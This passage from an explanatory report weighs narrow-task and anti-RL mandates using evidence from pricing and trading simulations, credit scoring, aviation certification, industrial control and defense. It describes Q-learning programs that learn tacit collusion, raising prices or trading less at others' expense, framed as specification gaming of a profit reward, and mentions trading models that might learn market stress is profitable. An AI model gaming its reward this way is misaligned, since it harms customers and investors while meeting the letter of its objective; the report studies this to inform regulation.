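At first, each program's rival sets prices almost at random. As random choices become rarer, the rival's price starts to depend on last period's prices, and the program's estimated value of a price cut comes to include the rival's reaction. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62. It gains 0.032 that period. If both firms then charge about 1.54, it loses 0.073 in the next period (0.069 after discounting), and prices take several more periods to recover. The estimated value of the cut falls below that of keeping the price unchanged, even though the program never reasons about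 its rival.

Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs captured 70% to 90% of the profit gap between competition and monopoly. In the main experiment they captured 85%, which made their profits about 44% higher than under competition. The share was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It dropped to 16% when Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, and programs with no memory of past prices made only modest gains.

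Whether this is specification gaming depends on whose purpose the reward is meant to serve. The programs earn the seller the profit it asked for. But the public lets sellers pursue profit because competition normally turns that pursuit into low prices, and the programs defeat that purpose. A hospital would want to fix a faulty dosing reward, whereas a seller has little reason to investigate why its program has stopped undercutting competitors.

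### Did the programs learn to punish?

Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that firms maintain by punishing whoever undercuts. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to their old level. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

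Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced that pattern in 1,024 pairs of programs and argued that it isn't punishment. They switched learning off and forced one program to *raise* its price, which helps the rival. In 960 pairs, the rival still responded with the same kind of price drop. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

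They also computed the best possible plan against each frozen program, which may involve undercutting repeatedly instead of once. Most single price cuts lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting before they found such a plan. In five further pairs, trained to the original study's stopping rule, the gain was smaller, at 10.4%.

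I find the new explanation more convincing for these programs because it accounts for why even a price increase sets off a price war. But customers pay the same high price under either explanation.

The choice of remedy depends on why the programs' prices are high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from separate training runs, the average price was 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, down from 67% for frozen programs trained together. Calvano and colleagues had earlier paired separately trained programs but let them keep learning, and the programs regained most of their profits within tens of thousands of periods. A rule that requires frozen models could therefore block one route to high prices, provided competitors train separately. It would not prevent high prices when a common supplier has trained the programs together.

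The two studies differ on how much the effect depends on having few possible prices. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices only 24% of the way to the monopoly level, a profit gain of roughly 37% by the demand formula. This may be partly because they stopped training after two million steps, while Calvano and colleagues continued until behavior settled.

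### Traders that held back

Calvano and colleagues warned that their analysis "cannot be applied to financial markets as it stands", because supply and demand work differently there and firms usually have less market power. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, adapted the analysis to securities trading. In their model, two speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total order from the speculators and noise traders, so a speculator who buys more raises the price it pays.

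Let $D$ be the gap between the asset's true value and its average value, and suppose each unit ordered moves the price by $\lambda$. Leaving out the noise, a speculator who orders $x_1$ while the other orders $x_2$ earns

$$\big(D-\lambda(x_1+x_2)\big)\,x_1$$

Competing speculators each order $D/3\lambda$ and earn $D^2/9\lambda$. If they acted as one, each would order only $D/4\lambda$ and earn $D^2/8\lambda$, which is 12.5% more. Each would still have an incentive to cheat, because ordering $3D/8\lambda$ while the other orders $D/4\lambda$ earns about 12.5% more again. Ordering less also makes the price less informative, because the speculators' orders move it only halfway to the true value, compared with two thirds of the way under competition.

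Dou and colleagues gave each speculator a Q-learning program and ran 1,000 sessions for each market they studied. In a market with little noise and many price-sensitive investors, the programs captured about 75% of the gap between competitive profits and those of a perfect cartel. That share is similar to the pricing result, but the gap is much smaller here, so profits were only about 10% above the competitive level.

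The programs earned extra profit in one of two ways, depending on the market. Where noise was low, the last period's price revealed whether one of them had traded too aggressively, and after a large price move both traded aggressively for about two periods. When the researchers removed the last period's price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

Where noise was high, the programs didn't react to each other. If a large order happened to coincide with a burst of noise buying, it lost a lot of money, so the program gave large orders a very low estimated value and stopped trying them. If a large order happened to do well, the program repeated it until the estimate fell back to a realistic level. Because only the effects of bad luck lasted, both programs drifted toward small orders. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial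 stupidity".

The second route counts against the idea that a shorter horizon makes RL safer. Lowering the discount factor reduced the extra profit in quiet markets, as theory predicts. In noisy markets it made almost no difference, even at 0.05, which gives little weight to profits beyond the current trade. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory or complexity could deter the first kind of collusion but make the second worse.

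A ban on RL would remove that bias, which arises because a program learns only from the results of orders it placed. A supervised model that forecasts the asset's value learns from every recorded outcome, whatever orders anyone placed. But someone would still have to decide how much to trade on the forecast, and traders compete through that decision.

### Does it happen in real markets?

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and profits fell as the number of speculators grew. Hedge funds often train such systems in simulated markets before using them, which makes the long training less of an obstacle. Using identical programs may also be realistic. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that trading firms often build on similar underlying models, which makes this kind of coordination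 easier.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" on the grounds that it means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. This is a strong legal point, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement. But it doesn't show that the other investors in the simulation lost any less money.

Evidence from shops and petrol stations is more developed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices "now substantial". The most cited example is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins only where they had competitors, and in places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, as one would expect if the software weakened competition. But the researchers inferred which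 stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in pricing behavior and couldn't see how it worked, so they couldn't tell whether RL was responsible.

Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in a 2023 model that simple pricing rules that respond automatically to a rival's price can raise prices without learning or punishing rivals. A seller could write such a rule in one line of code, and a ban on reinforcement learning (RL) would not cover it. How an RL program learns also affects prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted pricing programs moved to competitive prices once they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged.

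### The 620 cutoff

Credit scoring, which ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay, is about as narrow as an AI task gets. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy US mortgages, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with scores below 620. Investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, and a loan to a borrower who scored 620 was easier to sell than a loan to one who scored 619.

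*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) compares loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Loans above that line were easier to sell. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost the same, so if lenders treat them alike, loans just above the line should default at about the same rate as those just below, or slightly less often. But among subprime loans with little documentation of income, there were about twice as many loans just above 620 as just below, and those above defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often.

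Their explanation is that lenders checked borrowers who scored 619 carefully, because they might have to keep the loan, and those who scored 621 less carefully, because they could pass it on. Lenders stopped collecting information that the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job looked secure, and nobody had to falsify a score.

Bubb and Kaufman later argued that lenders had adopted a credit score of 620 as their own signal for when to look harder at an application, so the jump in defaults doesn't show that selling loans made lenders careless. In both accounts, lenders checked applications less closely above 620. The accounts differ on whether money from investors was the reason, which is what matters for the claim that people game a score when they are paid on it.

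*The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) supports that claim more directly because it doesn't depend on one cutoff. It studied subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, as lenders sold more and more of their loans. Lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A default model fitted to the early years then predicted too few defaults in later years, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported facts mattered most.

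An invented example shows how this can happen even when every reported number is true. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and loan size. 700 have secure jobs and default 5% of the time, and 300 have insecure jobs and default 25% of the time. A careful lender turns away 200 of the second group. Of its 800 loans, 60 default, so a model trained on its records predicts a default rate of 7.5%. If a lender that sells its loans stops asking about jobs and accepts all 1,000 applicants, the model predicts 75 defaults, but 110 occur.

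The mortgage lenders' use of the score is an example of performative prediction, in which predictions affect the outcomes they predict. The lenders made their model less accurate because they profited from its errors while investors took the losses, whereas the cancer center that withheld radiotherapy made its model look more accurate. Falling house prices also raised defaults, so the lenders' behavior can't explain every bad forecast. Still, the case is evidence against the view that narrow models are safe because they don't pursue goals. The lenders used a narrow model to pursue profit, and a rule requiring narrow tasks would have allowed it.

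The US responded by trying to change the lenders' incentives. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally requires firms that package loans for sale to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, though regulators later exempted a large class of ordinary mortgages.

### What supervisors restrict

Financial supervisors mostly regulate how firms test models and how much damage a model can do, and let firms choose the task and training method. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to have people independent of each model's developers challenge it, to monitor it in use and to compare its predictions with outcomes. This comparison would eventually expose a model that predicts mortgage defaults badly, but borrowers can take years to default.

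Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. EU standards from 2017 also require a kill function, which lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once. In August 2012, when the SEC rule was already in force, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later penalized Knight for inadequate controls.

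Limits and kill switches would not catch the speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated, because these controls stop programs that trade too much, and the speculators made their extra money by trading too little. Validating each program separately could also miss the problem, because the high profits depended on how the programs behaved together. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain suspect pricing programs and test them in a copy of the market, which they could never do with human managers.

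Credit rules come a little closer to restricting the model. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, which discourages lenders from using models they can't explain. (EU law goes further by classing the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.) But a lender could train a model with reinforcement learning and still comply if it could give accurate reasons for each refusal.

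In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule about what a system optimizes for. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest when they used predictive technology that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. The rule covered technology that predicts investors' behavior as well as technology that optimizes for it, so it could have applied to a simple classifier. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

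Since then, supervisors have described the risk more often than they have made rules against it. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents in its oversight report for 2026, but the report created no new requirements.

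The SEC has also approved at least one use of RL in trading, a Nasdaq order type that Dou and colleagues cite as a sign that RL is spreading. The system adjusts how many milliseconds certain orders wait before they can trade. A ban on RL would forbid it, although its task is narrower than those of many classifiers.

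## What has happened in aviation, power and industrial control?

Aviation comes closest to having tried a narrow-task mandate. Between 2021 and 2026, European guidance on machine learning in aircraft covered models trained on fixed datasets and left out reinforcement learning. The regulator treated this as a first stage and has since drafted guidance for it. Data-center cooling and chemical processing had no comparable limit, and companies in both have let learned controllers run real equipment within bounds set by engineers.

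### Five years of European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and equipment in the EU. In December 2021, before any binding rule existed, it published a concept paper telling companies what it was likely to require. The first version, Issue 01, dealt with systems that assist a person. It covered "only an initial set" of techniques, in practice supervised models that are trained before installation and do not change afterwards.

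Issue 02 followed in March 2024. It added systems that act on their own under human oversight, and some objectives for unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabeled data. EASA also defined reinforcement learning but left it to "a next update".

| Document | Date | Kinds of learning covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 01 | December 2021 | Supervised | Guidance |
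| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Supervised, some unsupervised | Guidance |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft, August 2025 | Supervised | Planned for June 2026 |
| Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds RL and symbolic AI | Comments closed in August 2026 |

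The rule proposal would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications, because under the EU AI Act, aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans to extend the framework later to RL and generative AI. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. Companies could therefore have EASA's final guidance on RL well before any binding rule covers it.

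The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry standard together. Their draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only "non-adaptive" (frozen) supervised models. A second issue will add techniques such as reinforcement learning. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, which suggests that agreement is slow even on the easier techniques.

EASA's proposed Issue 03 removes two limits by covering RL and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). It still applies only to systems built for specific jobs, and EASA considers general-purpose intelligence impossible to certify at present, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned, unofficial commentary on the draft's opening chapters. So EASA now treats a policy trained by trial and error as narrow if it is built for a specific job.

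### How critical a system may be

The guidance also limits which jobs a learned model may do. Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware an assurance level from A to E, according to how bad a failure could be. EASA will initially accept supervised models only at level C or below, and unsupervised ones only at level D.

EASA says it set the limit because it has little experience of such systems in operation and because there are not yet accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

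Those levels are hard to confirm by testing alone. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each hour, independently of other hours, its chance of running for $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$, so a tester needs about $3/p$ failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $p$.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Usual target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | What Issue 02 would accept |
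|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | Neither kind of model |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Neither kind of model |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Supervised |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Supervised and unsupervised |

The targets apply to a failure of the whole function, so a backup system can make up for a weaker model. For conventional software, engineers rely on a disciplined process instead of such tests. Every line of code must serve a written requirement, but a neural network has no such lines to inspect.

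The industry draft also stops at level C for onboard equipment. For air traffic control, it is slightly more permissive than Issue 02 because it allows one assurance level that EASA excludes on each of the two scales used.

### How learning assurance works

EASA replaces line-by-line inspection with learning assurance. This means taking planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new data.

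EASA needed something new in part because a standard software check works poorly on neural networks. Testers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program. But *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that nearly any input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

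One use case in Issue 02 is a visual landing guidance system, developed with the company Daedalean. For a camera model that finds the runway, learning assurance would go roughly as follows. The developer first defines the operational design domain, the set of conditions the model is meant to handle, which might cover distance from the runway, light and weather. The developer then collects images that represent that whole domain and checks that the labels are right. After training, the developer tests the model on separate images and estimates a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do on images it has never seen.

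Last, the developer freezes the model, moves it to the aircraft's computer and shows that the move hasn't changed its behavior. EASA calls the whole sequence W-shaped because it adds a second "V" of design and checking to the one engineers already use.

The X-ray network that recognized hospitals would probably have failed such an assessment if its stated domain had included other hospitals. The care-program score might have passed if its requirement was to predict cost, because learning assurance compares a model with its requirements and the score predicted cost well. Choosing the wrong requirement is less of a problem for perception tasks in aviation because anyone can check where the runway is.

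*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools for meeting them. Developers still have to work out much of the method themselves.

### Why a learned policy is harder to assure

Most of these steps assume that each input has a known correct output. That assumption fails for a policy that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, because several steering angles may be acceptable at a given moment, and whether one was good depends on what the policy does next.

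The test data are a bigger problem. A camera model doesn't move the camera, so engineers can test it on recorded flights. But if a steering policy turns a little more sharply than the pilot did, the aircraft leaves the recorded path, and the recording no longer shows what the camera would have captured.

Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 0.1% chance of taking the aircraft into a situation the tests didn't cover. Over 100 seconds, the chance of this happening at least once is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. After that, the error rate measured in the tests may not apply. By contrast, a camera model that is wrong on 0.1% of test images should be wrong on about 0.1% of similar new ones, however many it sees.

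This difficulty comes from letting a model's outputs determine its later inputs, so it isn't specific to RL. A supervised model trained to copy pilots' steering would drift off the recorded path in the same way. A rule that barred the RL policy but allowed the supervised model would address only part of the problem.

RL adds the need to check both the simulator and the reward. Developers usually train such a policy in a simulator, and if the simulator overstates how well tires grip wet concrete, the policy can learn to brake too late. Tests in the same simulator will miss this error, so someone has to compare the simulator with real taxiing, ideally using data that wasn't used in training. The reward needs a separate review because a policy can pass every performance test while maximizing a badly chosen reward.

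EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 doesn't specify what the agency would require of rewards or simulators. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft extends assurance from training data to training scenarios, which must also be correct, complete and representative. That wording would plausibly cover the range of situations in a simulator, but it doesn't obviously cover a reward that reinforces the wrong behavior. Researchers have begun to fill the gap. For example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing kind of safety argument to a wheeled vehicle trained with RL.

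Aviation has experience with a reward function that people have reviewed. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the advisory with the lowest expected total penalty in each situation, and the results were stored in a fixed table. Standards bodies published requirements for ACAS X in 2018.

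ACAS X solves the same kind of problem as reinforcement learning, but it calculates the solution from a known model. Its designers could adjust the penalties it minimizes and rerun large sets of simulated encounters until they judged the advisories acceptable. So aviation had accepted a system that optimizes over time before EASA published any guidance on machine learning, but it lacked a way to assure systems that learn to do so.

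### The American approach

The FAA started later than EASA and has worked from individual applications. When a company proposes a system, it and the agency agree on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations and record the agreement in a document called an issue paper.

The best-documented example is Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network, and chose this function because a failure would have minor consequences (level D). Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain and its training data, along with test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out this means of compliance.

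It was also close to ideal for supervised learning. The older algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for as many flights as Collins wanted to simulate, so labels were easy to produce and their meaning was in little doubt.

The FAA thinks the draft industry standard that EASA hopes to use puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It would rather have evidence of properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behavior outside the intended domain.

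In principle, this leaves more room for RL, because a frozen policy could meet such requirements however it was trained. But one of the properties is precision, defined as how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data, so an RL developer would have to negotiate another measure. The FAA also plans to start with frozen models in low-risk functions, so its first approvals should closely resemble EASA's.

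Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that if the two regulators don't converge, companies will have to certify the same system twice, and the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all save money under a common process. Their account of how the regulators differ is still useful. It suggests that the choice between a general standard and case-by-case review affects cost and speed more than it affects which training methods are approved first.

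### A safety rule or a first stage?

The limit on RL looks mainly like a first stage. EASA had already announced the extension in Issue 02. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists Issue 03 as an extension of technical scope within a phase running from 2024 to 2027. EASA also left out symbolic AI for just as long, though symbolic AI reasons from explicitly stated knowledge and has no reward to game.

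There is some evidence for the other reading. SAE International and EUROCAE told an FAA meeting that their restriction to supervised models trained in advance reduces risk, because it rules out learning in use and limits how a model can be built into a larger system. That is a safety reason, but ruling out learning in use would still allow a policy trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen. Neither this explanation nor EASA's reasons for its limits on criticality cover systems that exploit a badly written reward.

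A company that wanted to certify an RL policy in 2022 would have had no agreed list of objectives to meet, and a temporary gap in guidance can keep a product out as effectively as a ban. A supporter of the mandate could reasonably reply that a safety regulator should admit each technique only once it knows what evidence to ask for.

No evidence shows that the limit reduced failures. Testing this would require comparing similar functions with and without the limit, and there is no set of approved RL systems to use in the comparison. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of any machine learning system only by the end of 2025. A good record over the next few years wouldn't settle the question, because the approved models will be frozen, supervised, confined to less critical functions and mostly watched by a pilot, and nobody will be able to tell which restriction helped.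 On its page about the rule proposal, EASA says it expects the rules to "maintain the current level of safety" and to help innovation and efficiency.

The trend since then has been toward fewer restrictions. Issue 02 allowed no reduction in the assurance level for software and hardware items that contain a learned model. According to the essay on Proposed Issue 03, a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower than usual, except where a failure could have the most catastrophic effects.

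### Cooling by prediction and by RL

Power grids and industrial plants can't postpone sequential control until the guidance is ready. Operators adjust them every few minutes, and each adjustment affects what they can do next. Engineers have automated such decisions for decades with model predictive control, which chooses a series of actions $u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}$ over the next $H$ steps to minimize a total cost:

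$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(x_t,u_t)\qquad\text{with every } x_t \text{ and } u_t \text{ within set limits}$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant, such as its temperatures and pressures. The controller carries out the first planned action, measures the result and plans again. Reversing the sign of the cost gives much the same objective as in RL, but with a fixed horizon and explicit limits. A mandate barring every system that optimizes a total over time would outlaw equipment that refineries have used since the 1970s.

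The best-known learned controller in industry, Google's system for cooling data centers, began as something closer to supervised learning. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on data-center records to predict energy use, temperature and pressure, then used the predictions to recommend settings. Google reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly.

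Gamble and Gao describe that version in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the combination expected to use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out, and operators could take over at any time. Energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over the first months. Google deliberately limited the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings.

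A rule that permitted only supervised training might well have allowed this system, since its networks learned to predict recorded measurements. The open-ended part was the search over actions. A rule on decision authority would have stopped the 2018 change, and the operators would not have had the relief it brought.

Google later used RL more directly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a learned controller at two commercial sites, run with Trane Technologies, which makes building controls. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The researchers distinguished limits on actions, which a program can check before it acts, from limits on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. Limits on conditions give weaker protection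 because the program must predict whether an action will break them.

Without such limits, a reward for saving energy would favor switching the cooling off. Once they are in place, cooling is one of the most favorable settings for RL, because a meter measures the energy precisely, most effects appear within hours, and an operator can usually reverse a bad setting before anything breaks. None of this is true of treating a sepsis patient, so the savings are weak evidence on whether hospitals should use RL for dosing.

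In a similar case at a chemical plant, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an RL controller run part of a distillation process for 35 days in early 2022 without human intervention. Staff had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't handle that section. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and the companies reported about 40% less steam use than under manual control. Yokogawa sells the technology, and companies rarely publicize controllers that disappoint, so we can't tell from these figures how often RL works in a plant. But a complete ban would give up savings like these at sites where it does work.

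### Keeping a simulated grid running

The effects of a bad action can spread much further on a power grid. If one line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it and its load moves to other lines, which may then overload. Operators can often relieve a line at almost no cost by changing how other lines connect at a substation, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

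RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, set up a series of public competitions to test whether learned policies could help. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the 2020 round. In one track, the programs had to keep a simulated network of 36 substations running in five-minute steps while an adversary disconnected lines. The winning entry, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored about 59 on a scale where doing nothing earned 0 and the maximum was 100.

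The leading programs narrowed the task by cutting tens of thousands of possible switching actions to a much shorter list, mostly leaving the grid alone until a line neared its limit, and trying candidate actions in a simulator before choosing one. Their developers added these limits to score better, not because a regulator asked for them. The result is encouraging for anyone who would rather limit such programs than ban them, a choice discussed in "Could optimization be bounded instead of banned?"

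These simulated results are much weaker evidence about safety. The programs checked their actions against the same simulator that decided whether they had succeeded, which they could not do on a real grid. Grid operators also care most about the rare week that ends in a blackout, and a good average can hide it.

### What officials tell plant operators

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, from pumps to power stations. The agencies ask operators to consider whether they need AI for a job, to test it before it affects live equipment, to keep people responsible for decisions and to make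 sure a plant can run safely when the AI fails.

It advises most strongly against using large language models for safety decisions. It contains no general ban on RL and isn't binding. The EU AI Act is binding, and it classes AI as high-risk when the AI serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. That classification depends on what the system does in the plant, so it applies equally to a supervised classifier and an RL policy if either can shut down a turbine.

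## What does the evidence from defense show?

In defense, the most serious reported harm involves a system that scored people, a task that most versions of a narrow-task mandate would permit. The best-known US military system trained with reinforcement learning has flown only in tests, with a pilot on board who could switch it off. Comparing the two shows that the harm a system does depends heavily on how people use its output. It doesn't show which kind of training is safer, because the first system was reportedly used in a war and the second only in tests.

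### A score for suspected militants

On April 3, 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The officers said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant.

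The military disputed this account but, according to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, did not deny that Lavender exists. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarized the military's position that the data is only advisory. The officers' figures below come from the passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024).

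| | What the officers said | What the military said |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| How officers used it | As a list of people to kill | As advice to analysts |
| Review of each target | Often about 20 seconds | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Errors | About 10% of the people marked | No figure given |

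In both accounts, a person approved each strike, but the accounts differ on what that approval involved. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the system and its test results are secret.

### What a 20-second review can catch

If the officers' figures are right, the review was too short to correct the score. Nover cites a *Guardian* report that the system identified 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the list was wrong, it contained about 3,700 people marked by mistake. (The figures don't reveal how many of them the army killed.)

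About 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, so 3,700 mistakes would mean the system wrongly marked roughly one in 600 non-militants. If it had been tested only on non-militants, it would have been right 99.8% of the time.

The average error rate also doesn't show which targets are the most doubtful. The officers said the number of targets changed with the score the army required. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are misidentified, and the army then lowers the required score, adding 17,000 people, of whom 16% are misidentified. The error rate for the whole list would be about 10%, but the people added would be more than three times as likely to be misidentified as those already on it.

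The label was reportedly also loosely defined. One source told +972 that the training data counted some civil defense workers as Hamas operatives. The 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people for links to Hamas, and a person can have such a link without being a fighter. A system can match its label well even when the label is wrong, as with the care program that used cost to represent need.

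One officer said reviewers spent the 20 seconds mainly confirming that the target was male. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are misidentified and 20 of those 100 are women, this check removes the women and leaves 80 errors among 980 people, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 8%. To catch the rest, reviewers would have to examine the underlying intelligence, and the officers said the army did not require them to do so.

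On this account, Lavender would pass a rule that allowed only supervised training, or one that allowed only labels and orderings as outputs. A rule requiring a person to make the decision would block it only if the rule also defined what counts as a real review. Utah's draft for clinical AI includes such a definition, and Israel's reported practice would not have met it.

An older and better-established case also shows that a narrow classification task can get the wrong people killed, even when a person approves the result. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British military inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software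 followed rules written by engineers, so the case has no bearing on how to train a model.

### Dogfights with a safety pilot

Flying a fighter requires continuous control. The pilot adjusts the stick and throttle many times a second, and each adjustment changes what happens next. Nobody can write down the correct stick position for every instant of a dogfight, so a rule that limited AI to labeling and ranking would leave it little to do in the cockpit.

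DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in 2019. In August 2020, AI agents from competing teams fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). The program then moved to the X-62A, a real F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person.

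According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the military had historically prohibited machine learning in such aircraft because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. This rule restricted a technique, which is rare in defense, and it applied to supervised learning as well as RL. The X-62A provided independent control by carrying safety pilots who could disengage the AI, though they never had to during the dogfights.

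The software also had to follow safety norms in flight, which The Debrief says included protocols for avoiding the ground and other aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2024), DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes 21 test flights that progressed gradually from defensive maneuvers to 1,200-mph encounters less than half a mile from the other aircraft.

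Those numbers suggest that the limits mattered more than the switch in the most dangerous moments. Two aircraft closing on each other at 1,200 mph cover half a mile in 1.5 seconds, so a safety pilot has very little time to recognize a mistake and act. A pilot can much more easily stop a slower error, such as a dive that continues too long, because they can see the ground approaching. Lavender's reviewers had more time, but nothing they could see in 20 seconds would have told them whether a man was a militant.

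The safety record is encouraging but covers only 21 flights. Even if none of them had an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

### What the trials revealed about rewards

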